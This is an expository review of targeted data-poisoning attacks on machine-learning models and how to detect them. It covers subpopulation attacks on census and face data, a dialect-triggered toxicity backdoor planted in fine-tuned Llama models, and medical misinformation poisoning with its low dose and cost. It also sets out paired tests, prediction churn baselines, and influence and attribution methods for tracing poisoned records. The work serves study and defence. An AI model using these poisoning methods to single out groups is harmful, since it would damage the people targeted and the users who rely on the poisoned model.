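Jagielski, Severi and colleagues attacked a small neural network trained on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records. The network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the target damage for the most affected groups.

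| Groups | Matching, α = 1 | Matching, α = 2 | Clustering, α = 1 | Clustering, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 46.7% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 66.7% |
| Average of worst five | 21.0% | 19.5% | 34.3% | 36.7% |
| Average of worst ten | 14.8% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 22.4% |

In the last column, the worst of the 100 clusters lost 66.7 points. The averages imply that the sixth to tenth worst clusters lost about 8 points on average, so the most and least damaged of the ten worst were at least 58 points apart. Rose and colleagues cite a difference of 44 points among ten groups, which matches the gap between the worst cluster and the average of all ten.

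Some of this spread is probably noise. The clusters had only 40 to 50 training records on average, and picking the worst results afterwards favours runs where chance increased the damage. For the matched groups, the worst damage fell from 46.7% to 25.0% when the attacker doubled the amount of poison. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues attribute this to the irregular way neural networks train, but retraining noise and small test groups could also cause it.

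With $\alpha=1$, attacks on the five worst clusters lowered accuracy on the rest of the population by only 1.4 points on average.

Anti-discrimination law would recognise some of the matched groups. For Black women whose education ended with high school, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In a separate test, a network predicted gender from face photographs. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for one group of Latino and Middle Eastern people, and by 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45. This network received only pixels, so it must have learned features related to ethnicity and age without labels for them.

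Jagielski, Severi and colleagues also proved that a learner has no defence if it decides each group's label only from that group's own records. The attacker can cancel out those records by adding an equal number of false ones, as with the rare inputs of Hanneke and colleagues. Real networks also learn from neighbouring groups, which offers some protection. No group's accuracy fell to 0%, even with twice as many false records as true ones.

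Existing defences worked for some groups but not for others. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly discards the training records that the model fits worst. It reduced the damage to one group of faces from 48% to 0%, but for another group the damage rose from 24% to 26%. Once poison has biased the model, it may fit the group's clean records worst, so TRIM discards those instead.

### How much poison each group takes

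Rose and colleagues instead fixed the damage at half the group and measured difficulty, which is the smallest amount of poison that causes this damage, as a share of the clean data.

The attacks were on linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. Training penalises records that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The attack first needs a target model, a linear classifier that gets the group wrong but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible. It then adds poison records one at a time, each time choosing the record on which the current model does worst compared with the target model. The number of poison records needed depends heavily on the choice of target model. For one group, the attack took 87 poison records with a good target model and 647 with a poor one.

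For the first set of experiments, Rose and colleagues generated 1,430 artificial datasets, each with two clouds of points, one per class. They varied the distance between the clouds and the share of random labels, divided each dataset into 16 clusters, and attacked the points in each cluster that belonged to one of the two classes. They excluded the groups that the clean model already mostly misclassified, which left 12,317 groups.

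When the clouds overlapped or many labels were random, almost every group was easy to attack and the differences between groups were small. In one such dataset of 2,000 records, the hardest of four example groups to attack took 70 poison records, or 3.5% of the dataset. When the clouds were well separated, the scores of four example groups ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%. Groups are therefore safer on average when the clean model is accurate, but how much safer varies widely between groups.

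The second set of experiments used 15,682 records from the Adult data. Rose and colleagues formed 4,338 groups by matching up to three attributes, and included only people who earned $50,000 or less. They excluded 1,602 groups that the clean model already got mostly wrong, which left 2,736. The difficulty of the attacks again varied widely. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an earlier interactive article by the same researchers, gives the example of two groups that the clean model classified perfectly. Attacking divorced craft and repair workers took 281 poison records, while attacking people who had never married took 1,490.

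### Why the loss difference predicts difficulty

Rose and colleagues compared difficulty with four properties of each group. Its size, the clean model's accuracy on it and the clean model's loss on it had no clear relation to difficulty in either set of experiments. The loss difference had a strong one. It is the extra loss on the clean data that a model must accept in order to get at least half the group wrong:

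$$D(G)=\min_{h:\ \text{error on }G\,\ge\,1/2} L(h;S_c)\;-\;L(h_c;S_c)$$

Here $h_c$ is the clean model, $S_c$ the clean data, and $L$ the total loss. Nobody can search every possible $h$, so Rose and colleagues trained a set of candidates on flipped labels and took the best one.

$D(G)$ determines the minimum number of poison records an attacker needs. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on clean and poison records together. A model that gets the group wrong has a loss on the clean records at least $D(G)$ higher than the clean model's, so the poison records must offset that difference. If each poison record can favour the wrong model over the clean one by at most $m$, the attacker needs at least $D(G)/m$ records, ignoring the small penalty that training places on large weights. With a loss difference of 300 and $m=3$, the attacker needs at least 100 records.

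How hard a group is to attack depends on who else is nearby. If the group lies at the edge of its cloud of data points, the boundary can tilt across it and misclassify few other people. If it lies in the middle, any straight boundary that misclassifies it also misclassifies many of its neighbours, and their correct records pull the boundary back. Attacking one central group took more than 800 poison records.

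Clean accuracy and clean loss do not capture this because they describe only where the group lies relative to the boundary. A group close to the boundary may still be hard to attack if the model confidently classifies the people around it. Group size does not measure position. In one artificial dataset, two groups of similar size lay about equally far from the boundary, and the clean model classified both entirely correctly, yet one required twice as much poison as the other. The poisoning distance that Xu and colleagues use for single images is also incomplete because it measures how far the model must move, but not how much the move worsens its performance on other inputs.

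The correlation may partly come from the method. The candidate models that determine the loss difference also served as targets for the attack, so a group without a good candidate would look hard to attack on both measures. The scores also come only from known attacks, and a better attack could change the ranking.

### Two groups of clerical workers

The loss difference is hard to guess from a description of the group. Rose and colleagues compared two groups of women in clerical jobs who differed only in their census relationship status. The "not in family" group had a difficulty of 0.07, or roughly 1,100 poison records, and the "unmarried" group had a difficulty of 0.02, or roughly 310. The groups made up 1.3% and 1.1% of the training data, and the clean model classified both perfectly.

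One property that people can interpret sometimes helped explain how hard a group was to attack. The attacked groups contained only people with low incomes, but others who fit the same description could earn more than $50,000. Attacks tended to be easier when there were more of these high earners, since their correct records already pull the model towards the answer the attacker wants. Rose and colleagues found this pattern among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly. But even when 20% to 30% of the people who fit the description had high incomes, difficulty varied widely from group to group.

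A group's score is also a poor measure of any one member's robustness. Rose and colleagues first required the attack to make the model misclassify every member, but a few outliers often determined the result, so they lowered the threshold to 50%. In a group of 200, the score is therefore the amount of poisoning at which the hundredth person is misclassified. The first may be misclassified after a few poison records, and the last may withstand far more than the hundredth. In 37% of the Adult groups, the clean model already misclassified at least half the members. These groups were excluded, so even the members the model classified correctly have no score.

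### Larger models and smaller groups

Unlike a straight boundary, a neural network's boundary can bend around a single group. *Fragile Giants* reports 1,626 poisoning experiments with networks of different sizes on the Adult data, online comments and photographs of celebrities. The attacker flipped labels within the group. At $\alpha=2$, where two thirds of the group's labels were false, target damage was 89% higher for the largest model than for the smallest on the Adult data, 45% higher on the comments and 22% higher on the photographs. The difference was largest for a group of 314 harmless comments about Buddhists, on which BERT Tiny, a very small language model, lost 2 points of accuracy and the larger BERT Medium lost 82.

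Poisoning did little damage to the smallest groups, on average only 4% for comments and 9% for photographs, presumably because the networks classified them mainly from other records. Damage generally rose with group size, whereas Rose and colleagues found that size doesn't matter. In *Fragile Giants*, the amount of poison grows with the group, so a group of 5,541 comments received about 18 times as many false labels as the group of 314. Rose and colleagues instead counted how many poison records each group needed. This difference in method, the networks, or both could explain the contrast.

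Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attacked a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They chose one of 17 groups defined by sex, age or both, and relabelled between 5% and 100% of its pneumonia cases as healthy. When they targeted patients under 20, the network missed significantly more pneumonia in that group, with no significant change overall. But this took many false labels. With half of the group's cases relabelled, the network still missed pneumonia less often in the under-20s than in patients overall, by 4 percentage points, and with three quarters relabelled, it missed pneumonia 5 points more often. Neither gap was statistically significant.

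Their vulnerability score measures how quickly this gap widens as the attacker relabels more cases. It was highest for patients under 20 (3.85) and lowest for those aged 40 to 60 (0.94). Group size explains part of this difference. Patients aged 40 to 60 made up 44% of the training images and 42% of the test images, so any harm to them also raises the overall miss rate and narrows the gap. Patients under 20 made up only 6% of the training images and 8% of the test images.

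An attack can also harm a group the attacker did not target. When Kulkarni and colleagues targeted girls under 20, the score was −0.18 for the girls and 1.99 for boys of the same age. The girls' score is uncertain because the test set had only 137 X-rays of them, but attacks on other age groups also harmed neighbouring age groups.

### Dialects as triggers in language models

The way people write to a language model can mark them as members of a group. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with up to 200 poisoned examples. Each poisoned example paired a prompt in African American Vernacular English with a toxic reply based on a racial stereotype. With about 5% poison, the larger model's replies had a toxicity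 score of 35.07 for prompts in this dialect and 4.47 for the same prompts in Standard American English. Without poison, the scores were 5.30 and 0.80. The attack works like a backdoor whose trigger is the dialect, which the victims use without knowing that it is a trigger.

The results were erratic. With 15,000 ordinary examples and 50 poisoned ones, the larger model scored 16.58 for the dialect. With 200 poisoned ones, it scored only 2.43, while the smaller model scored 66.1. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but these figures don't support that. They report one score per setting, so random differences between training runs may explain much of the variation. The experiment shows that an attacker can single out speakers of a dialect, but we can't tell whether those speakers are easier to target than others, because the same attack wasn't run with Standard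 English prompts.

Speakers of less common languages may be more vulnerable to data poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that an attacker could more easily fill a large share of the web text in such a language, but it does not measure this.

### Attacks on a class or a fairness measure

A group can also consist of all inputs with the same correct label. Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, updated a trained network on a small set of CIFAR-10 images, half of them poisoned, to make it misclassify trucks. Accuracy on trucks fell by 51.14 percentage points, while no other class lost more than 5.27. A developer who checks accuracy for each class would notice this immediately. Demographic groups are much harder to check, because combinations of just three attributes can define thousands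 of them.

Other attackers try to widen the gap in how a model treats two groups. One common measure of this gap, the statistical parity difference, is 0.15 if a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women. Another, the equalized odds difference, compares the groups' approval rates separately among people who would repay and people who would default, and takes the larger gap. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, proved that enough poison can push both measures to their maximum of 1 in a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that weighs each attribute separately. Their poison records pair one group with "yes" and the other with "no", and give all other attributes random values. As the attacker adds more of these records, the other attributes stop predicting the label and group membership predicts it almost perfectly, until the model decides by group alone. The proof assumes the attacker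 can add unlimited poison, so it doesn't show how much a real attack would need.

Fairness attacks also work when several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *Fairis* (2026) cites an attack by Kasyap and colleagues that increased disparity by as much as 90%. This figure is relative, so a disparity of 0.10 would grow to 0.19.

Fairness measures, like accuracy, can stay the same when predictions within a group change. If poisoning turns ten women's approvals into refusals and ten other women's refusals into approvals, the statistical parity difference does not change, although twenty women receive a different decision.

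## Comparisons of average scores with individual predictions

Accuracy, like a fairness measure, does not show changes in individual predictions that cancel out. It is also noisy, so a developer may miss losses even when no gains offset them.

### Separate and paired tests

For a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy on 10,000 random cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/10{,}000}$, or 0.3 percentage points. If the developer tests the clean and poisoned models on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is 0.42 points. Thirty extra errors lower accuracy by 0.3 points, but two equally accurate models would show a drop at least that large about 24% of the time, so the drop gives the developer no reason to suspect an attack. It would have to reach about 0.7 points, or 70 errors, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

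Testing both models on the same cases removes much of this noise, because a case that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. A test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947 uses only the cases that exactly one of the two models gets right. Let $b$ be the number of cases that go from right to wrong and $c$ the number that go from wrong to right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these cases is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of at least $b$ losses is then

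$$p=\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}$$

The same 30 extra errors can be overwhelming evidence or almost none, depending on how many other predictions changed.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss | Probability if the models are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 | one in a billion |
| 130 | 100 | 30 | 3% |
| 280 | 250 | 30 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

In the example with 300 losses and 250 gains, the paired test gives a probability of about 2%, while a test for separate samples would give about 12%.

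Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this one-sided version of the test to check whether compressing a language model makes it less accurate. One form of compression lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.29 points on about 20,000 questions. The paired standard error was 0.14 points, and the test gave a 2.5% probability of such a drop if compression had no effect. If the original and compressed models had been tested on separate samples of the same size, the standard error would have been about 0.49 points, and the drop would have been indistinguishable from noise.

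The paired test cannot detect a change in one person's prediction. If nothing is wrong, a single loss has a probability of 50%, and even four losses without any gain have a probability of about 6%. The test also cannot detect any number of losses if there are equally many gains, and it covers only people in the test set.

Dropping test questions whose results rarely change would be a mistake when looking for poisoning. A targeted attack can change a prediction that is otherwise perfectly stable, and a developer who had dropped that question could not detect the change. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping such questions to shorten the test, since they add no signal. They ran a model ten times with some added randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it got right every time or wrong every time.

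### Changes without any attack

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) measured retraining noise by training the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs. Yet the network classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%.

These results fit together because the errors are nearly independent. Jordan found that a network's error on one image says almost nothing about whether it will get another image wrong, so lucky and unlucky images roughly cancel in every run. If image $i$ is misclassified in a share $\varepsilon_i$ of runs, the variance of accuracy over $n$ images is

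$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. For 10,000 images, a standard deviation of 0.145 points means that the sum of $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ is about 210. The probability that exactly one of two runs classifies image $i$ correctly is $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, so this happens for about 420 images, or 4.2% of the test set. The total number of images each run classifies correctly typically differs by only about 20.

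Fixing the seed may not remove this noise from a poisoning experiment. Jordan replicated a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting parameters produces as much disagreement as changing the seed, although the result depended on the length of training. Replacing one training record also disturbs training slightly, so even harmless poison could change as many predictions as a new seed would. Only averages over several runs can separate the poison's effect from the noise.

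In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 models for each. Changing the starting parameters often made the models disagree more about individual inputs than changing the order of the data or which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training (dropout). An experimenter who reshuffles the data but reuses the starting parameters may therefore underestimate how much predictions vary by chance.

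Developers rarely retrain on exactly the same data, though. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* imitated ordinary updates on census, credit and mortgage data by comparing a model trained on all the records with one trained on 95% or 50% of them. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* redrew the whole training set for nine chemistry tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. Each new set was a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the original but drawn from it at random with replacement, so it left out about 37% of the original records. The table compares these results with those of Jordan and of Kübler and colleagues, who also ran one unchanged language model repeatedly, sometimes on different hardware or software.

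| Source | Difference between the two models | Change in average score | Predictions that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kübler and colleagues | none except rounding errors in computation | at most 0.14 points | 1.3% to 2.8% |
| Jordan | seed | about 0.2 points | about 4.2% |
| *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* | 5% of the records | almost none | 0.7% to 2.9% |
| *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* | half of the records | almost none | 4.2% to 5.8% |
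| *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* | new bootstrap sample | 1.3 to 4.2 points | 8.0% to 21.8% |

The first two rows leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. The bootstrap figures probably overstate the background variation against which a small attack should be judged, because bootstrapping replaces about a third of the data and few attackers can replace that much. The chemistry training sets had only 304 to 4,658 molecules.

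The share of predictions that changed is evidence of poisoning only if it exceeds the baseline for the same model and data. If an attacker added 5% false records to the census data and 3% of the predictions changed, that share alone would not be evidence of an attack, because adding 5% more genuine records changed 2.8% of them.

A count for the whole test set is still a crude baseline, because ordinary changes are concentrated among certain people. Before each update, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* trained several nearly equally accurate models on the old data and recorded which predictions differed between them. For standard networks, those predictions included 73% to 85% of the ones that changed after the small update and 47% to 68% of the ones that changed after the large update. A changed prediction would be strange for an image that thousands of clean runs classified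 correctly, but not for Jordan's 36.2% image.

### What an edited model can conceal

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) edited trained models directly to test how much an individual prediction can change without affecting the average score. They used four datasets: HELOC (applications for home-equity credit), Adult (census incomes), COMPAS (rearrests of defendants in Florida) and German credit records. Their models were sets of decision trees. Each tree sorts a person into one of its end points, or leaves, and the model adds up the values of those leaves and converts the sum into a probability.

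If a model has enough leaves, someone with access to it can raise some leaf values and lower others so that the sum changes for one person but stays the same for everyone else in the training and validation data. Chou and colleagues proved that this works for any prediction if the model is flexible enough, which roughly means it has at least as many adjustable values as there are people. The exceptions are people who share a leaf in every tree, because their predictions always change together.

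They measured average performance with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and allowed it to worsen by at most 1% of its value. Within that limit, they could reverse the decision for every person in the validation data except one, who was in the Adult dataset. They could also move a prediction across the decision threshold to 0.9 or 0.1 for 99.9% of people in HELOC and Adult, 91% in COMPAS and 30% in the German data. They confirmed the method by editing models for 40 randomly chosen people per dataset.

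The low figure for the German data reflects its small validation set of 200 people, because each person affects the average more when fewer are tested. If the Brier score were 0.17, a 1% increase would allow the total squared error to grow by $0.0017\times200=0.34$. Moving a borrower who repaid from 0.6 to 0.1 adds $0.9^2-0.4^2=0.65$, which exceeds that limit, but moving them to 0.49 adds only 0.10. With 2,000 people the limit would be 3.4, which no change to a single prediction could exceed, because it can add at most 1.

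Chou and colleagues changed the model and left the training data alone, so their results show how much an average can hide but not what poisoning can achieve. A poisoner cannot set the leaf values and must find records that make the developer's own training produce the same result, which may be impossible with a realistic number of poisoned records. The two attacks also require different audits, because an auditor who has the training data and code can expose an edited model by retraining, but retraining on poisoned data would produce another poisoned model.

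In a second experiment, Chou and colleagues chose among thousands of models from ordinary training runs, without editing anything. The runs used different methods, settings, seeds and ways of preparing the data. With the same 1% limit, at least one of these models reversed the original decision for 4.6% of people in Adult, 12.8% in HELOC, 38.4% in COMPAS and 48.5% in the German data. These shares grow with the number of models, so they are not comparable with the changes between two models in the table above.

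The shares fell only to 3.4%, 9.3%, 22.9% and 35.0% when a model also had to match the original on other averages, which measured how well it ranked people, how well its probabilities fitted the outcomes and how evenly it treated protected groups.

Average scores also don't measure the accuracy of predictions that can't be checked against outcomes. In another test, Chou and colleagues used models of extreme wildfire growth to estimate how much of the risk is due to climate change, which required predicting what would have happened in a pre-industrial climate. They could edit the models to move the estimate from 32% to anywhere between −1,530% and 100% while keeping the Brier score on real fires within 1% of its original value. With the additional checks, the range was still 4% to 100%.

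### Poisoned medical language models

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues planted false medical claims in a popular dataset for training language models (AHRQ PSNet, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). They report replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001% of the data, with misinformation about vaccines (quoted in Futurism, *Poison the AI Well*). This took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

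The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose, while the models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A news report reposted as Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* puts the share of harmful answers at over 7% at the 0.001% dose and over 10% at the 0.01% dose.

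These accounts leave unclear whether the 4.8% increase is relative or in percentage points. If it is in points and refers to the same experiment as the 7%, the share of harmful answers roughly tripled, from between 2% and 3%. If it is relative, the share rose by about a third of a point, which would be hard to distinguish from noise.

The same team estimated that poisoning a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. This estimate assumes that the attacker needs a constant share of the data. It may be too high, because Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of documents was enough for their backdoor. However, spreading false beliefs about vaccines is a different task from teaching a model to respond to a trigger.

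Checking individual answers worked better than benchmarks. Alber and colleagues compared the models' output with a database of established medical relations. They caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what they flagged was harmful. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also recommends such checks and concludes from their study that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence of safety.

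A later study found much larger effects with much more poisoned data. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to real patients' notes. The model recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients after clean fine-tuning and for 20.4% after fine-tuning on answers that discouraged vaccination.

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on three sets of medical exam and research questions after fine-tuning it entirely on poisoned answers. They conclude that clean and poisoned models perform at the same level, but their figures don't quite support this. On one set, MedMCQA, the model that discouraged vaccination scored 69.88% and its clean counterpart 73.58%. That 3.7-point drop is nearly four standard errors, even if we treat the scores as coming from separate samples. A paired test on the same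 questions would probably have strengthened the evidence.

Another drop, on PubMedQA, is less convincing. The model poisoned to recommend dangerous drug combinations scored 61.2%, 6.5 points below its clean counterpart. But the two other clean models scored 64.3% and 61.6%, so the clean score of 67.7% looks unusually high. A third poisoned model, which recommended unnecessary scans, did slightly better than its clean counterpart on all three sets. The standard errors also don't include variation between fine-tuning runs, which Jordan found to be large for at least one language model. Still, the MedMCQA result suggests that heavy poisoning of this kind can cause a detectable drop in an average score, though that drop was only 3.7 points, compared with a change of 79 points in vaccination advice.

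The choice of baseline can matter more than noise. A smaller model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, recommended vaccination for 26.4% of patients before any fine-tuning, 93.5% after clean fine-tuning and 2.0% after poisoned fine-tuning. The poison seems to have lowered the rate by 24 percentage points compared with the original model, but it lowered the rate by more than 91 points compared with the model fine-tuned the same way on clean data.

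### Attacks that averages reveal

Indiscriminate attacks are much harder to hide. Khan and Abusaqer measured a drop of 7.05 points for logistic regression with 20% wrong labels. On their 2,000 test images, that is more than six standard errors, even if these are calculated as though the clean and poisoned models had been tested on separate samples. The developer can see that something is wrong without a paired test or repeated training.

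Accuracy also limits how many predictions can have changed. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* proves that the share of predictions on which two models differ is at most the sum of their error rates, because two models that give different answers cannot both be right. This limit is useful when both models are very accurate. If each is right in 99% of test cases, they can disagree on at most 2%. A developer can therefore use accuracy alone to rule out widespread changes in such a model, at least for people like those in the test set, but any particular person's prediction could still be completely reversed.

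### Reporting that shows individual shifts

Researchers could show changes in individual predictions by reporting how many go from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another. They would need to report the same counts for pairs of clean models. Kübler and colleagues object to using such counts as a warning sign because there is no theoretical value to expect from a healthy model. In their tests, one compressed model changed 8.7% of its scores and lost no accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. Their objection is sound if the aim is to find out whether a model has become worse on average. But researchers need the counts to find out whether people receive different decisions, and they can compare them with the counts from repeated clean training.

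Counts of flips miss shifts that do not cross a threshold, and they do not apply to models that predict a number, such as a dose of warfarin. In both cases, researchers can report quantiles of the per-instance shift. Suppose poisoning lowers the predicted probability of repayment by 0.4 for 100 of 10,000 applicants and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean shift is only −0.004 and the median is zero, but the shift at the 0.5th percentile is −0.4. If the attack affects only one applicant, the minimum is the only quantile that shows it.

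Noise is also greatest at the extremes, so the number of training runs matters. With five clean and five poisoned runs, an applicant whom the poison does not affect still has a 1 in 252 chance that all five poisoned outputs fall below all five clean ones, because there are 252 equally likely choices for the five lowest outputs. This would happen to about 40 of 10,000 unaffected applicants. With ten runs of each kind, the chance is 1 in 184,756, and it would probably happen to none of them. Five runs of each kind may be enough to test a suspicion about one named person, but a search for unknown victims needs more runs.

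The same problem arises with groups, such as the worst clusters in the income data. Researchers can avoid it by using half of the training runs to find the worst group and the other half to measure its loss.

Some researchers have begun to propose measures for individuals. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) trains many decision trees of similar accuracy on US employment data and calculates how much their predictions for each person conflict. It compares ways of varying the training data, of which bootstrapping seems to work best for finding people with conflicting predictions. Research on poisoned language models still relies mainly on averages. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) expands the usual single measure of performance on clean inputs into several, but the results of Chou and colleagues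 suggest that these will catch only some of the changes.

Developers can also reduce the noise by averaging models trained on different bootstrap samples. In the chemistry tasks, averaging five such models cut the number of changed predictions by 40% to 54% without loss of accuracy. Averaging five networks trained on the same sample had no consistent effect.

All these comparisons require a clean model, which developers cannot train if they don't know which records are false. They can use the last model trained before the suspect data arrived, but then the changes in predictions include those that any ordinary update would have caused.

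## Tracing a changed prediction to training records

A developer who has no clean model can still investigate a suspicious prediction using the poisoned model and its training data. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) splits this work into two tasks. Target identification finds the test inputs the attacker targeted. Adversarial-instance identification finds the training records that caused a given wrong prediction. If a rejected applicant complains, the lender already has a possible target and needs only the second task. A lender who suspects tampering but has no possible target must start with the first, which Hammoudeh and Lowd say no one had studied beyond very simple settings.

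Both tasks depend on training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training record contributed to one prediction. In least squares, the weights on the training labels give these contributions exactly. Ordinary neural networks have no such formula, so researchers approximate the contributions.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how removing one record would change a prediction, without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning in 2017. The derivation starts from a model trained to minimise its average loss over $n$ records $z_1,\dots,z_n$:

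$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\hat\theta$ for their values after training, and $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ for the loss on record $z_i$. Now give one record $z_k$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. Training then minimises $L(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z_k;\theta)$, and at the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$ the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

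Differentiating this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon=0$ shows how the parameters move:

$$\left.\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The formula uses the inverse of $H$ because a record can move the parameters further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

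The last step goes from the parameters to the prediction. Let $z_t$ be the suspicious input paired with the label that the model gave it. Removing $z_k$ takes away a weight of $1/n$, so $\varepsilon=-1/n$, and the loss on $z_t$ changes by approximately

$$\frac1n\,\nabla\ell(z_t;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta)$$

If this number is large and positive, removing $z_k$ would make the model less likely to give its current answer, so $z_k$ may be poisoned.

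For example, suppose a model predicts the same value for everyone and the five training labels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, training sets $\theta$ to the mean, which is 4. The record labeled 10 has a gradient of −6, and $H$ is 1, so removing it should lower the prediction by an estimated 6/5, or 1.2. The mean of the other four labels is 2.5, so the prediction actually falls by 1.5. The estimate is off because it extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in the record's weight, and removing one record out of five is a large change. With 1,000 records, the same calculation would be off by 0.1%.

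### Groups of records and deep networks

Attackers usually plant many records, and influence functions can give badly wrong estimates of a group's combined effect. A group's score is usually the sum of its members' scores. As Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, this ignores interactions between records, such as those between near-duplicates.

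Suppose 50 identical poison records pull one prediction towards 1, while a penalty as strong as one record pulls it towards 0. The trained model predicts 50/51, or about 0.98. Removing one copy gives 49/50, also about 0.98, so each copy appears to have almost no effect. Removing half of the copies still leaves the prediction at 0.96. The influence scores of all 50 copies add up to a fall of about 0.02, but removing them all would lower the prediction by 0.98, to 0.

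Deep networks cause further problems. The derivation assumes that the loss has only one minimum and that training has reached it, but a deep network's loss has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. A network with a million parameters also has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers can only approximate its inverse.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of giving a record more weight mirrors the effect of removing it. They ranked training records by each effect and compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The agreement was 0.91 for logistic regression on pictures of clothing, with an added weight of 0.001, but −0.05 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Even an exact calculation of the effect of a small change in weight may therefore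 be no help in predicting what would happen if a record were removed from a network's training data.

### Gradient tracing and retraining on subsets

Gradient tracing avoids the Hessian by following the training run itself. When a training step uses record $z_k$, it moves the parameters against that record's gradient. This lowers the loss on $z_t$ if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite directions. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these effects:

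$$\text{TracIn}(z_k,z_t)=\sum_{s}\eta_s\,\big\langle\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_s),\,\nabla\ell(z_t;\theta_s)\big\rangle$$

The sum runs over the training steps $s$ that use $z_k$. $\theta_s$ is the model's parameters before step $s$, $\eta_s$ is the step size divided by the number of records in the batch, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A high score means training on $z_k$ pushed the model towards its current answer for $z_t$. Gradient-matching attacks exploit this effect.

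In practice, developers save the parameters at a few checkpoints and compute the gradients only at those checkpoints. This still requires one gradient for each training record at each checkpoint, and the method cannot be used if the developer kept no checkpoints.

The most direct way to trace a changed prediction is to retrain the model with records left out. Leaving out one record at a time takes 50,000 training runs for 50,000 records, and random variation between runs would hide most of the effects. Datamodels, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2022, get more information from each run. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output for the input whose prediction changed (the target). A linear regression then estimates how much the presence of each record raises or lowers that output. Estimating 50,000 weights still takes at least 50,000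 runs, unless the researchers assume that most weights are zero. At five minutes per run, that is about 174 days on one machine, though the same runs can be used for any number of targets.

TRAK, from 2023, approximates such a regression with only a few trained models. It treats each network as linear near its final parameters and uses random projection to compress every record's gradient into a few thousand numbers. This compression makes it feasible to correct for similarities between records, much as the inverse Hessian does. With 4,096 numbers for each of 50,000 images, the compressed gradients take up about 0.8 gigabytes per model.

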